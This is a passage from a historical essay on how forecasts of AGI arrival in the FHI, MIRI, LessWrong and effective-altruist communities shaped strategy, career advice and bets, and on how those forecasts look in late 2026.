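AI tied with nanotechnology weapons as the most likely cause of extinction, but it ranked seventh of eight as a cause of at least a million deaths. Participants apparently thought that AI probably wouldn't kill a million people, but that if it did, it might well kill everyone. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the results should be taken with "a grain of salt". They had left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and the examples participants found easiest to imagine may have influenced their estimates.

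The survey provides little evidence of when participants expected superintelligence, because they could give AI the same 5% whether they expected it in 2030 or 2090. The figure combines the chance that superintelligence arrives by 2100 with the chance that it then kills everyone. A participant who gave it a 50% chance of arriving by then would have put the second chance at 10%, and one who gave it a 20% chance of arriving would have put the second at 25%.

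Studying a broad range of risks made sense for people who looked a century ahead and didn't know which technology would come first. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) named biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and superintelligent machines as sources of the century's most severe existential risks, without ranking them by date. If the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) had been confident of AGI within fifteen years, the same range of projects would have been hard to defend. But a move to shorter timelines doesn't seem to have caused FHI's later turn to AI. Its interest grew after 2009, and the median participant at its 2011 conference still expected human-level AI in 2050.

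### Build Friendly AI first, or enhance people first?

The Singularity Institute was much more ambitious than FHI. In a video that appeared online in 2011, Yudkowsky said it had begun from the idea that someone had to build a Friendly AI, and "'Someone' is us." By early 2013 its official position was more cautious. Muehlhauser and Yudkowsky agreed on bylaws under which MIRI would build such an AI only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser hoped it would not be necessary. In the October conversation Yudkowsky said the work need not happen "in MIRI's basement", but he still expected success to come from a project that had put safety first from the start.

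Muehlhauser admitted it was reasonable to ask how a nonprofit could finish before the rest of the world built AGI. Karnofsky thought the problem was far too big for Yudkowsky's team and needed an academic field, like string theory. Yudkowsky answered that he couldn't see how everyone could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody learning to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier. He estimated that only 10% of the work concerned the AI's goals and 90% concerned building the rest of the AI rigorously enough to preserve them, and publishing that 90% might help a careless competitor.

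A long wait for AGI would have given MIRI more time for theory, but its much richer competitors would have had the same extra time, so the wait would not by itself have made this plan more promising. The plan depended on AGI needing a few deep ideas more than money and computers.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, argued that people could have recognized the plan as a bad one at the time. Dai, a computer engineer known for work on cryptography, had objected to it since 2004. His 2025 post makes five main criticisms:

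- MIRI would have relied on its own untested answers to disputed philosophical questions.
- A small team could not be confident of having found every hidden safety problem.
- The plan would have given a small group power over the whole world.
- Most people would not have agreed to this if they had known about it.
- The plan encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race.

On the second point, Dai argued that a sufficiently cautious team would never switch the AI on, making the project pointless, and that a team that did switch it on would be reckless. In the discussion he compared this to cryptography, where experts have published proofs that a system is secure and others have broken it years later because a proof relied on a false assumption. Another participant replied that a team could try to solve the problem and not build the AI if it failed. This is a fair answer to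 the charge of pointlessness, but the team would still have to judge whether it had succeeded.

LessWrong members also disagreed about whether this had been MIRI's plan. Oliver Habryka, who runs the site, had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade. He remembered a strategy of making technical progress, building a research field and improving the judgment of people who would make important decisions about AI. The statements from 2011 and 2013 support Dai's account of what Yudkowsky wanted, but the bylaws suggest that the institute was less committed. Habryka's memories mostly concern a later period.

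Dai proposed instead to make people more intelligent before attempting AI. In 2004 he suggested that the institute study human cognition and plan for intelligence amplification, and by 2011 he was proposing cloning or embryo selection to produce many more exceptional geniuses. Some of the children would grow up to work on Friendly AI, and in the meantime people would try to delay AI. He credited Vinge's 1993 essay with the general idea and Shulman with a 2009 version based on repeated embryo selection.

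The expected date of AGI should have mattered a great deal to plans for human enhancement. Suppose a program beginning in 2011 needed 10 years to develop embryo selection, 25 years for the children to grow up and train, and 15 years for their research. It would finish in 2061, which is 19 years before the median date for the Singularity in LessWrong's 2011 survey but 21 years after Müller and Bostrom's median for human-level AI. Someone who accepted the later date could have relied on enhancement alone, but someone who accepted the earlier one would also have needed a way to delay AI by two decades.

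In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky wrote that he was not strongly confident that Friendly AI was easier or safer than human enhancement, and that he might switch jobs if somebody found a better way to enhance people. So his choice to work on Friendly AI did not depend on being sure that AGI would come too soon for enhancement to help. MIRI considered enhancement too. Its *2013 in review* (2014) includes a paper on embryo selection by Bostrom and Shulman, who was then on MIRI's staff.

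Few people pursued enhancement, and Dai suspected that Yudkowsky's optimism about building Friendly AI had discouraged others, though he admitted that he had no direct evidence. Another participant recalled several conversations from the previous few years in which people assumed that MIRI was already working on enhancement. That misunderstanding may also have kept people away, but such recent conversations are weak evidence of what people believed around 2011.

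Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who described his reply as about a quarter devil's advocacy, thought intelligence enhancement might not have helped. Existing geniuses mostly don't work on AI safety, and he believed they had done more to advance dangerous AI than safe AI. If more geniuses speed up both kinds of research equally, the order stays the same. For example, if safety needs 60 years and AGI needs 40, doubling the speed of both cuts the times to 30 and 20, and AGI still comes first.

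The answer could change if AGI also depends on hardware that improves at its own pace. If extra geniuses shorten the wait for AGI only from 40 years to 32, safety comes two years before AGI. Byrnes thought superintelligence needed ideas more than computing power, so he would probably reject the assumption about hardware. He also argued that most of Dai's criticisms would apply to anyone who built superintelligence, including a large international project, and that a bad plan could still be better than every alternative.

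Dai now favors pausing or slowing AI to gain time. Enhancement depends on such a delay even more than it did in 2011, since a child born in 2027 will not turn 25 until 2052.

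## How did expected dates shape people's careers?

Someone who wants to make AGI safe usually has to train for years first, and the training achieves little if AGI arrives before they finish. Yet between 2008 and 2016, people giving career advice in these communities seldom mentioned when AGI would arrive. They wrote mostly about shortages of money, jobs and mathematical talent. Advisers began to cite timing more explicitly around 2016, and most of the advice to cut training short because AGI may be near came later.

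### What does a six-year doctorate cost?

Suppose that at the beginning of 2010 someone can either start work on AI safety immediately or spend six years on a doctorate first. Either way, they stop working in 2050 or when AGI arrives, whichever comes first. Suppose also that AGI is equally likely to arrive in each year if it hasn't arrived already, and that the doctorate produces nothing useful. If the median wait is m years, the chance that AGI hasn't arrived after t years is 2^(−t/m). The person's expected working years are the sum of this chance over the years they would work if AGI didn't arrive.

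| Median date | Chance that AGI arrives during the doctorate | Expected working years without it | Expected working years with it | Gain in usefulness per year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 19% | 21.6 | 16.2 | 33% |
| 2070 | 7% | 32.0 | 26.2 | 22% |

The doctorate takes up between five and six expected working years on both timelines. It is less worthwhile on the early one because fewer years are left in which to use it, but the difference is surprisingly small for medians forty years apart. Treating the median as a fixed date exaggerates this difference. If AGI were certain to arrive in 2030, the doctorate would have to make the person 43% more useful per year to be worthwhile, compared with 18% if the date were 2070.

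Doctoral students also do research. If they get half as much done as they would have without the doctorate, the required gains fall to 17% and 11%. Someone well suited to research could easily gain more than that, while someone badly suited might gain nothing. Personal fit could therefore matter more than the expected date of AGI, given the medians common around 2010.

The calculation gives a year of work the same value whenever it happens. Cotton-Barratt's argument for preparing for early AGI would strengthen the case for starting immediately, while Ord's concern about nearsightedness would weaken it.

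### Fellowships, donations and mathematics

The Singularity Institute's visiting fellowships offered a quick way to try its work. In the summer of 2009, 15 LessWrong members lived and worked in a house in Santa Clara, California. That December, Salamon (2009) invited others to join the institute's projects and "consider long term life paths", but her post, *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows*, gave no date for AGI. Fellows could write papers on decision theory, edit the LessWrong wiki, or help with The Uncertain Future, a website that calculated forecasts from people's own probabilities. Salamon welcomed "dazzling brilliance" at mathematics or philosophy, as well as management experience, extraversion and a legal background.

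Salamon's 2010 call, *Be a Visiting Fellow at the Singularity Institute*, offered stays of a week to three months, with flights, room and board but no salary. Such a short visit was a small commitment no matter when someone expected AGI, though one person replied that even a month without pay would be hard to manage. Someone who spent a month at the institute in 2010 wrote afterwards that nobody knew whether the Singularity was near, and that it might be too early for a particular individual to worry about it, but almost certainly not for society as a whole.

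Other people planned to earn money and donate it. In June 2010, a new network described in Lifeboat Foundation's *Existential Risk Reduction Career Network* (2010) invited people to find "a relatively well-paid job" and give much of their income to groups such as the Singularity Institute and FHI. Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, said in 80,000 Hours' *High impact interview 1* (2012) that organizations working on existential risk had too little money to hire many people. He thought most skilled people could therefore do more good by going into finance or software and donating.

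Muehlhauser made an exception for extraordinary mathematicians. He wanted people who had won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad or placed in the top ten in the Putnam, a North American university competition. His ideal team was Yudkowsky and "9 young John Conways", after the English mathematician. He thought this team might cost as little as $5 million a year. He also considered computer science, physics and the more mathematical kinds of philosophy useful, but not literary analysis or postmodern philosophy.

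Muehlhauser mentioned timing in the interview only to say that humanity would have many chances to destroy itself "in the next two centuries" and that AI looked like one of the first. This was a reason to choose AI over other dangers, and it would apply equally whether AGI was due in 2030 or 2090.

In *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, Muehlhauser (2012) recommended "meta-work" to people who were not ready to do research, which meant making money, building a community or improving their own abilities. His example of the last was Vladimir Nesov, who had done some original research but had spent most of the previous few years improving his mathematics. Muehlhauser argued that meta-work would be useful whatever direct work later turned out to be best, but warned that people who did nothing else for a while might never move on. He suggested that they donate a little, perhaps $15 a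 month, to strategy or direct work. His concern was about habits and would apply even if AGI were a century away.

Some advice assumed a long wait. A commenter on *Optimal Strategies for Reducing Existential Risk*, an early LessWrong post, called the work "a marathon not a sprint" and suggested raising children who could help. A child born in 2010 would turn 25 in 2035, so this plan made little sense for anyone who expected AGI by 2030. But the commenter was also thinking about energy and space colonies, and may have had no particular AGI date in mind.

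### When timing became a reason

80,000 Hours' *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* (2015) reports that by the end of 2015 some organizations had begun to find it harder to identify researchers they wanted than to raise funds. It describes a PhD as "a natural next step" that people could sometimes skip. It suggests that those interested in technical work should be able to do well in a top-20 doctoral or master's program in computer science or mathematics. It warns that the wider academic world did not yet respect the field, but says that people who left could fall back on jobs in the technology industry.

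A month later, 80,000 Hours explicitly gave timing as a reason to act on AI. *Is now the time to do something about AI?* (2016) cites Muehlhauser's very wide interval and the most-cited AI researchers' estimate of a 10% chance of human-level AI within about ten years. It compares this to learning that there is a 10% chance of aliens arriving within twenty years. It also says that the founding of OpenAI the month before had probably brought human-level AI closer, and concludes that "action is more urgent than before".

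This argument relied on the early end of the distribution, since the same researchers' median was still 2050. It was also combined with an argument about the shortage of talent, which would have justified recruiting people even if the dates had not changed. It gave people a reason to enter the field, not to shorten their training. The organization referred readers to its older career notes, which it considered "a bit out of date" but still roughly right.

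The long route lasted for some years. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) summarizes the advice of Leike, then a research scientist at DeepMind, which was to take a degree in computer science and mathematics, publish at least one paper, do a PhD, meet future colleagues at conferences, and then get hired. A school leaver who began a four-year degree in 2018 and then did a six-year doctorate would have finished in 2028, the year for which Legg was giving even odds of AGI.

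### How people explained their own choices

Legg's career is the clearest example of one that matched an early forecast. He co-founded DeepMind within about a year of publishing his forecast of AGI around 2025. Someone who thought AGI had only a few percent chance of arriving before 2040 would have had less reason to start a company to build it. But Legg already worked on machine intelligence and neuroscience, and he might have co-founded DeepMind even with a later forecast.

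Muehlhauser changed careers quickly without naming a date for AGI. He told 80,000 Hours that a few months after reading about the intelligence explosion, he decided to "change my whole life and help save the world", quit his job and moved to Berkeley. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, he recalled interning for a few months before the Singularity Institute hired him as a researcher in 2011. He became its director within months. The institute was small enough for an able volunteer to rise without a doctorate, so his fast start doesn't imply that he expected AGI soon.

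A doctoral student at Stanford trained for longer and chose a field that would suit many possible dates. Asked on LessWrong whether the Singularity had influenced their choice, the student said it was one factor in working on AI, but they had mainly expected AI to change the world whether or not a Singularity occurred. They chose research problems more for technical importance than for safety. Choosing a field that suits many dates is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it makes the influence of any expected date almost impossible to isolate.

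Another LessWrong member did give timing as the reason for changing plans. They had planned to start companies and give to charity later, but an article about expert forecasts made them fear that the Singularity might come first, so they decided to study mathematics and AI sooner than they had intended. They were also trying to avoid dying within the next 40 years, so self-preservation mattered as well as altruism.

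Most of the other accounts are about money, jobs and temperament. A mathematician who wanted to work on existential risk needed only $15,000 to $20,000 a year to live on, but worried most about finding a job that would leave time for that work. The fellowship program had not answered their emails. A high-school senior who replied to Muehlhauser's guide listed 11 reasons for choosing between global health and existential risk, none of them about when AGI would arrive. The reasons included better evidence for health charities, the fun of an "epic adventure" and the embarrassment of explaining AI risk at dinner parties.

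Ignorance about the future could also be a reason not to work on the Singularity. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson argued that there was still little worth saying about the subject and that others were already saying it well. He didn't object to a few people devoting their lives to it, but thought his own skills were more useful elsewhere.

These are all anecdotes, mostly from people who chose to discuss their plans on LessWrong. People who quietly left a doctorate because they expected AGI soon, or ignored the subject because they thought it was far off, would probably not appear among them.

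People also shortened their training for reasons that didn't depend on an early date for AGI. Daniel Ziegler left a machine-learning PhD at Stanford that might have taken six years, prepared for about six weeks and got a job at OpenAI, according to an 80,000 Hours podcast episode. He liked building things and wanted to influence how AI developed. Catherine Olsson, also on the episode, left a PhD in computational neuroscience, and *AI safety researcher career review* traces her path through OpenAI and Google Brain to Anthropic. AI companies had begun to hire engineers for AI safety work, which made a doctorate less necessary regardless of when people expected AGI.

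### Is there still time for a doctorate?

After 2022, many more people openly asked whether AGI would arrive before they finished their training. One first-year economics PhD student wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that they worried academic research was too slow to have any effect in time.

Lawsen (2023), in *Whether you should do a PhD doesn't depend much on timelines*, did the calculation with a real forecast. Lawsen was an adviser at 80,000 Hours but was giving a personal view. At the time, the forecasting site Metaculus had a median of July 2027 for AGI, with a 41% chance of arrival after January 2029, six years away, and a 9% chance that AGI had already arrived by the site's definition. If AGI had not already arrived, the chance that it was more than six years away was 41/91, or about 45%. Assuming work after AGI is useless, a six-year delay is worthwhile only if it multiplies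 a person's impact by at least about 2.2.

Lawsen thought that even this overstated the role of timelines. Such forecasts are unreliable, so the probabilities should be spread more evenly across possible dates. A PhD is also closer to a junior research job than to six lost years, and some careers require one. An early date can still change where useful work happens, though. Lawsen conceded that if AGI comes soon, it will probably come from scaling up existing systems, and academics have less access to the most advanced systems than people at companies do.

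A commenter objected that the best number of doctoral students for the community had probably fallen as forecasts became earlier, so a person should need to be a better fit for research before starting a PhD. The objection is fair and compatible with Lawsen's point that fit often matters more than the date for an individual. In my opening example, moving the median from 60 years away to 20 raised the required gain only from 22% to 33%. Moving it to three years away raises the required gain to about 300%, because the chance of AGI arriving before graduation becomes 75%.

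Recent advice from 80,000 Hours focuses on speed but doesn't tell everyone to give up their training. 80,000 Hours decided in 2025 to concentrate on AGI, and acknowledged that people with different timelines might disagree. In an interview with Qureshi (2026), its co-founder Benjamin Todd described three scenarios, from AGI by 2029 to a plateau lasting decades. He thought people could move into many jobs related to AI risk within months, especially in operations, communications and policy. But he didn't think everyone should bet on the earliest date, because a new graduate has much less influence now than a senior official and may gain more by waiting. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* likewise encourages strong software engineers to apply for jobs immediately, but also recommends a top machine-learning PhD as a route to leading research.

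In November 2026 the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said that the best thing for a promising student was to "drop out of university and join the labs now", according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI researcher suggests dropping out of university for AI*. He expected rapid progress over the next two years and thought AI would increasingly help to build better AI. Brown has a PhD himself, but said he studied before the current boom. He hires for a company that competes for such students, so his advice also benefits his employer.

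In *Advice to the New College Student in the AI Era*, Krishnamurthi (2026) instead concluded from recent progress that students should use college to gain deep knowledge, because AI tools are most useful to people who already know enough to notice when the tools are wrong. His argument is strongest if people will supervise AI for many years. If AGI will soon need no supervision, the skill of catching AI's mistakes may lose its value before students have much chance to use it.

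### Did people actually leave?

Some people changed their career plans because of when they expected AGI. Landymore's *AGI In the Sky* repeats a *Forbes* report about a student who left MIT because she feared she "might not be alive to graduate because of AGI". Briefly's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone* also quotes a more ordinary argument, that if AI will automate a career by the end of the decade, each year of college shortens that career by a year. Someone could accept this argument without fearing extinction or wanting to make AI safe. Such stories show that timelines can change a career, but reporters choose them because they are unusual.

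The closest thing to data is an MIT survey of 268 mathematics graduate students and postdocs from nearly 60 institutions, reported in Romero (2026), *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*. About 70% said they had become less likely to continue in academic mathematics over the previous few months, and 9% said more likely. The answers describe intentions about staying after a PhD or postdoc, so they don't show how many people left or whether anyone cut a degree short. Respondents had other reasons to leave, since 76% thought it would be harder to get a tenured job and 77% felt less motivated to do research. They were reacting to what AI could already do in mathematics rather than to a forecast of AGI.

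People who expect AGI soon don't always plan for it. DeepTech深科技's *如果AGI三年内到来，博士还值得读吗？* (2026) recounts a June 2026 talk by the Anthropic scientist Jascha Sohl-Dickstein. A talented graduate student had told him confidently that AGI would arrive within three years. Minutes later, the student described plans to finish a PhD, do a postdoc and look for a university job. Sohl-Dickstein urged young researchers to make their plans fit their beliefs and to avoid spending two years on a problem that the next model might solve on request, but he didn't say whether they should do a PhD. Muehlhauser had made a similar complaint in 2012, that people could believe reducing AI risk was humanity's most important task "without actually doing much about it".

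## When did expected dates move earlier, and how do the old ones look now?

Expected dates for AGI in these communities moved earlier around 2017. In 2012, an image classifier built in Toronto had already shown what neural networks could do, but the experts Müller and Bostrom polled over the following months still gave a median date of 2040. The earliest documents that record a clear shift come from the year after DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The dates that machine-learning researchers in general gave in polls hardly moved until 2023.

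### The alarm of 2017

AlphaGo surprised Yudkowsky, who had bet several thousand dollars that it would lose. He admitted this in a comment on a blog post by the economist Bryan Caplan (2017).

According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), its senior staff had come to think early AGI was more likely than before. They noted that AI was attracting more money and talent, and that leading companies now openly aimed at AGI. MIRI also lowered its estimate of how many breakthroughs AI still needed, because AlphaGo had gone from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the best within a few months, using fairly general methods and a great deal of computing power but no new conceptual breakthrough.

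A small change in the number of insights needed can greatly change the odds. In the earlier example of one insight every ten years, needing three instead of five raises the chance of AGI within 20 years from about 5% to about 32%.

MIRI's new estimate was still cautious. Its researchers disagreed with one another, but together they gave a "medium-to-high probability" to AGI not arriving by 2035, and they were only "moderately" more confident than a year or two earlier that it would arrive by then. Even so, MIRI named two consequences for its strategy. If AGI came early, few important new organizations would have time to appear, so MIRI's relationships with DeepMind, OpenAI and other existing groups mattered more. Early AGI would also probably resemble the machine learning of the time, which affected the research MIRI thought worth doing.

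MIRI began hiring software engineers to test safety ideas. It kept its new exploratory research private, partly to avoid helping others build AGI sooner. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) calls 2017 "a big transitional year" because the new projects relied much more on programming and experiments. This is the clearest case so far of an organization citing a changed timeline as a reason to change its work. But MIRI acknowledged that it had already been moving toward both changes for other reasons, and that the new estimate sped them up.

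Others were more alarmed. MacAskill remembers a "Great AI Timelines Scare of 2017", in which a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AGI could be five years away and expected progress to come mainly from scaling up existing methods. He now thinks they were remarkably insightful about the method but much too aggressive about the date. At the time, many other people he knew expected AGI in 10 to 20 years.

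Ord gave his account in the replies to Yudkowsky (2025), *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, which accused Oxford's effective altruists, among others, of having had bad timelines. He included figures that he had apparently never published before. In 2017 he had asked eight people at FHI, himself included, to draw their probability distributions for the arrival of AGI without seeing one another's. Bostrom did not take part. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034 (three people, one of them Ord), 2035, 2054 and 2079. The group's middle estimate was 2034, then 17 years away.

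Estimates at FHI seem to have changed quickly. When Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues there for probabilities in about 2015, the median ratio implied at most an 18% chance of AGI within 20 years. In Ord's exercise, six of the eight people gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2035. The two groups may have included different people or used different definitions, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain so large a gap. Ord posted the figures in December 2025 to defend Oxford's record, and did not name the other participants or say how he chose them. He included the dates 2054 and 2079, which suggests he did not select only the dates that now look good.

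By the standards of the time, 17 years was a short timeline. Ord quotes Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT a "short" timeline meant about 10 to 20 years, and a "long" one meant seeing no sign of AGI in the next 30. Ord's recent example of a long timeline comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median estimate for the full automation of remote work is 2045.

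Some people kept their early dates secret. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls a private talk in 2018 by two people close to Open Philanthropy. The speakers took short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality, because they feared that others would hear that AI was important but miss that it was dangerous. If many people behaved this way, public documents make the shift to earlier dates look smaller and later than it was.

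### A bet on human extinction by 2030

In January 2017 Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 in a bet on whether AI that nobody controls will end the world by 1 January 2030. Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if any biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth" on that date.

The bet is poor evidence of what Yudkowsky believed, though many people have since read it as his forecast. Scott Sumner, another economist, asked how it differed from an ordinary loan. Doubling the money in 13 years amounts to real interest of about 5.5% a year, and Caplan described the bet as mainly a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that. If Yudkowsky could earn 2% a year after inflation, his $100 would be worth about $129 by 2030, and he would expect to gain if he put the chance of extinction above 35%. At 5.5%, the bet would cost him nothing even if he thought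 extinction impossible.

Yudkowsky joked that he was betting partly to use Caplan's winning streak to save the world. Caplan had never lost a public bet, and Yudkowsky had just lost two large ones, on AlphaGo and on Donald Trump's election. He wrote that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but conceded that people might learn something from his feeling that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

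The bet is also about extinction, not AGI, so Caplan wins if AGI arrives in 2028 and leaves people alive. He writes in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he has since made a second bet on the same terms, paying Greg Colburn $250.

### Would people recognize that AGI was near?

In October 2017 Yudkowsky published *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, a reply to people who wanted to postpone safety research until AGI was closer. The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which psychologists let smoke into a room where students were filling out forms. Of the students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky argued that people hesitate because they fear looking foolish, and that a fire alarm makes it socially acceptable to leave, even though it is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is. He predicted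 that nothing short of AGI itself would serve as a fire alarm for AI.

His argument relied on several claims about forecasting:

- Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. In 1939 the physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he ran one.
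- The date depends on what the best-informed people know, and most experts are not among them.
- Researchers judge the distance by how hard the work feels with today's tools. Yudkowsky estimated that one graduate student could now do in a week anything that the whole field could do with neural networks five years before.
- Confident forecasters often have no model of progress. He once asked a panel of famous AI researchers, most of whom had agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing that AI could not do within two years. After a silence, only two of them answered, and tentatively.

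If he was right, an expert would say "I don't see how to build it" both fifty years before AGI and two years before it, so anyone who waited for a clear sign would act too late.

*Failures in technology forecasting?*, a 2020 reply, found the historical cases weaker than they look. It points out that the Wright story comes from a speech he gave in 1908, so he may have embellished it or been recalling a moment of frustration. Fermi's 90% left a 10% chance of success, and one-in-ten events do happen. Yudkowsky, Ord and the AI researcher Stuart Russell had all used the Fermi case, which suggests that clear examples may be hard to find. A few failures that somebody went looking for can't show how often experts are wrong. They do show that an expert's doubts don't guarantee failure, which is enough to conclude that people should not wait for experts to agree.

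Grace (2021) questioned the comparison with fires. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, the person surrounded by actors stayed put even though a fire alarm was also ringing. She argued that people usually come to accept a danger through accumulating evidence, discussion, and a few individuals who risk embarrassment by speaking early. Fear of embarrassment slows this process but doesn't stop it. Her 2016 poll of machine-learning researchers supports her argument. About two thirds already thought Russell's account of AI risk described at least a moderately important problem (*Some survey results!*, Grace 2017), and nearly half wanted more safety research.

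Events since then fit Grace's account better, because many people have moved their dates earlier without any single alarm. But Yudkowsky was right that the signs would remain arguable. In late 2025, a poll on the Effective Altruism Forum had a median answer of 2035 for AI that can do experts' intellectual work, but one commenter on *Quick Polls on AI Timelines* put the chance of AGI by then at much less than 1 in 10,000. Forecasters disagree even about a narrow measure. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037.

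Yudkowsky wrongly assumed that an AI that seemed smart in conversation would already be an AGI. Chatbots have seemed smart in conversation for several years, but they still can't do everything that people do with their minds.

### Why did researchers' dates hardly change?

Grace and her colleagues polled 352 machine-learning researchers in 2016 and repeated the poll in 2022. They defined HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom had, as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They estimated a probability distribution for each person and averaged the distributions. The average gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2061 in the first poll and by 2059 in the second, according to Grace (2022). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 poll that gave 2060.

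The researchers had become slightly more optimistic, because the wait fell by eight years while only six years passed. But the dates depended far more on the wording of the question than on the year of the poll. In 2016 the pollsters asked some people about HLMI and others about the automation of every occupation. They also asked some for a date and others for a probability. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports these median answers:

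| What machines can do | Wait until the chance is 50% | Chance within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 40 years | 10% |
| Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 90 years | 0.01% |

These answers are hard to reconcile. Every occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do all tasks can also do all occupations, and the second row should not come later than the first. Even for the same achievement, people gave later forecasts when asked for a probability instead of a date. Those asked for a date expected a 50% chance in 40 years, but those asked for the chance within 40 years said 30%.

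Asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the combined date from 2061 to 2138. In his essay, Yudkowsky cited this gap as an example of what happens when people estimate something they can't. Forecasts also depended on who was asked. Researchers who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in about 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had studied in North America.

The polls also covered 32 specific milestones. Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, found that the researchers polled in 2016 had done well at first. They had placed six milestones too early and six too late, among those whose dates he could check in 2023. The researchers polled in 2022 did much worse. ChatGPT reached five of their milestones about three months after the poll, when they had expected these to take four to ten years. They also predicted that a program would play poker at the level of a World Series winner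 in 2027, although one had already done so in 2019.

Alexander suspected that people pick a wait that sounds reasonable and give about the same number of years whenever they are asked. If so, the median milestone date should have slipped by six years between the polls, whereas firm beliefs about particular years would have kept it the same. It slipped by three. Some dates moved much earlier, from 2066 to 2037 for proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal and from 2051 to 2027 for matching the best students in the Putnam competition. The researchers had noticed progress in mathematics but had not applied it to the larger question.

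AI researchers finally moved their overall date in 2023, after ChatGPT's release. In a poll that AI Impacts says drew 2,778 responses, the combined date for HLMI was 2047, twelve years earlier than in 2022. The date for automating all occupations was 2116. The HLMI date had moved about halfway from the 2022 estimate to the FHI staff's median of 2034. However, the FHI staff were estimating when AGI would arrive, which may be an easier target than machines that do every task, including physical ones.

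### How do the old dates look in December 2026?

The Remote Labor Index helps to judge the old forecasts. It gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). AI still fails at most of these projects, and the test leaves out physical work and long-term jobs. AGI in the full sense has not arrived, but this rate of progress is very hard to reconcile with forecasts that AI would need another century to do remote work.

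The other result is in mathematics. In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by one model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, as Retraction Watch reported that month in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. People supplied the problems, whereas the pollsters' milestone required the machine to choose its own theorems. But the proving itself arrived about forty years before the date researchers gave in 2016.

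These results, together with the dates that have passed, support the following grades:

| Forecast | Expected date | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Good, 1962: intelligence explosion | 1978 | Failed |
| Yudkowsky, 2001: his institute's superhuman AI | 2005 to 2020 | Failed |
| Some safety researchers, 2017: AGI | about 2022 | Failed |
| Kurzweil, 1999: human-level machines | 2029 | Open |
| Vinge, 1993: greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 | Open |
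| FHI staff, 2017: AGI | 2034 (median) | Open |
| Müller and Bostrom's poll, 2012–13: HLMI | 2040 (median) | Open, probably somewhat late |
| Researchers, 2016: HLMI | 2061 | Looks too late |
| LessWrong, 2011: Singularity | 2080 (median) | Looks too late |
| Researchers, 2016: all occupations | 2138 | Looks much too late |
| Hanson, 2012: human-level AI at current rates | after 2112 | Looks much too late |

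The failed forecasts all came from people who expected AGI soon, but only early dates have passed so far. A median is harder to judge than a deadline because it leaves an even chance of a later date. The FHI participant whose median was 2024 has therefore done badly without being refuted. Similarly, Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, so its absence doesn't refute their forecast.

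As with Legg's forecast, anyone who keeps the same date while the years pass has become more optimistic. Drawing straight lines between the 10%, 50% and 90% dates in that poll puts about 21% of the probability before 2027. Removing that 21% moves the median from 2040 to about 2049. Many forecasters have moved their dates earlier. In a 2023 survey, LessWrong members gave a median of 2030 for AGI, and their date for the Singularity was 2040, forty years earlier than the date they gave in 2011. Voters in the Effective Altruism Forum poll gave 2035 for AGI and about 2038 for the Singularity, though the organizer suspected that people who work on AI had been more likely to vote.

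These newer dates are a reason to doubt the old ones, but they are still forecasts, and they come from communities that read one another. In the 2025 discussion, Ord said that FHI's dates had "held up well". Another commenter, titotal, objected that nobody can call a timeline good or bad before AGI arrives. Titotal is right that a final judgment has to wait, but 2034 fits the progress since 2017 much better than 2138 does, and people who have to plan can use that comparison now.

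Forecasts of the Singularity will take the longest to judge, because they require AI to transform the world as well as match people's abilities. In August 2026 MacAskill and two others bet a total of $60,000 that inflation-adjusted US output per person would grow at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Their opponents put up $240,000, according to *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026). At those odds, MacAskill's side gains on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%.

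## Did long timelines steer the money?

In December 2025 Yudkowsky accused Open Philanthropy, the largest funder in this history, of letting late AGI dates and low estimates of the danger determine its grants. He was largely right about the dates in its best-known report and those its leader had published. His account of the grants is much less accurate, because Open Philanthropy had explained in 2016 that it was acting on a small chance of early AGI.

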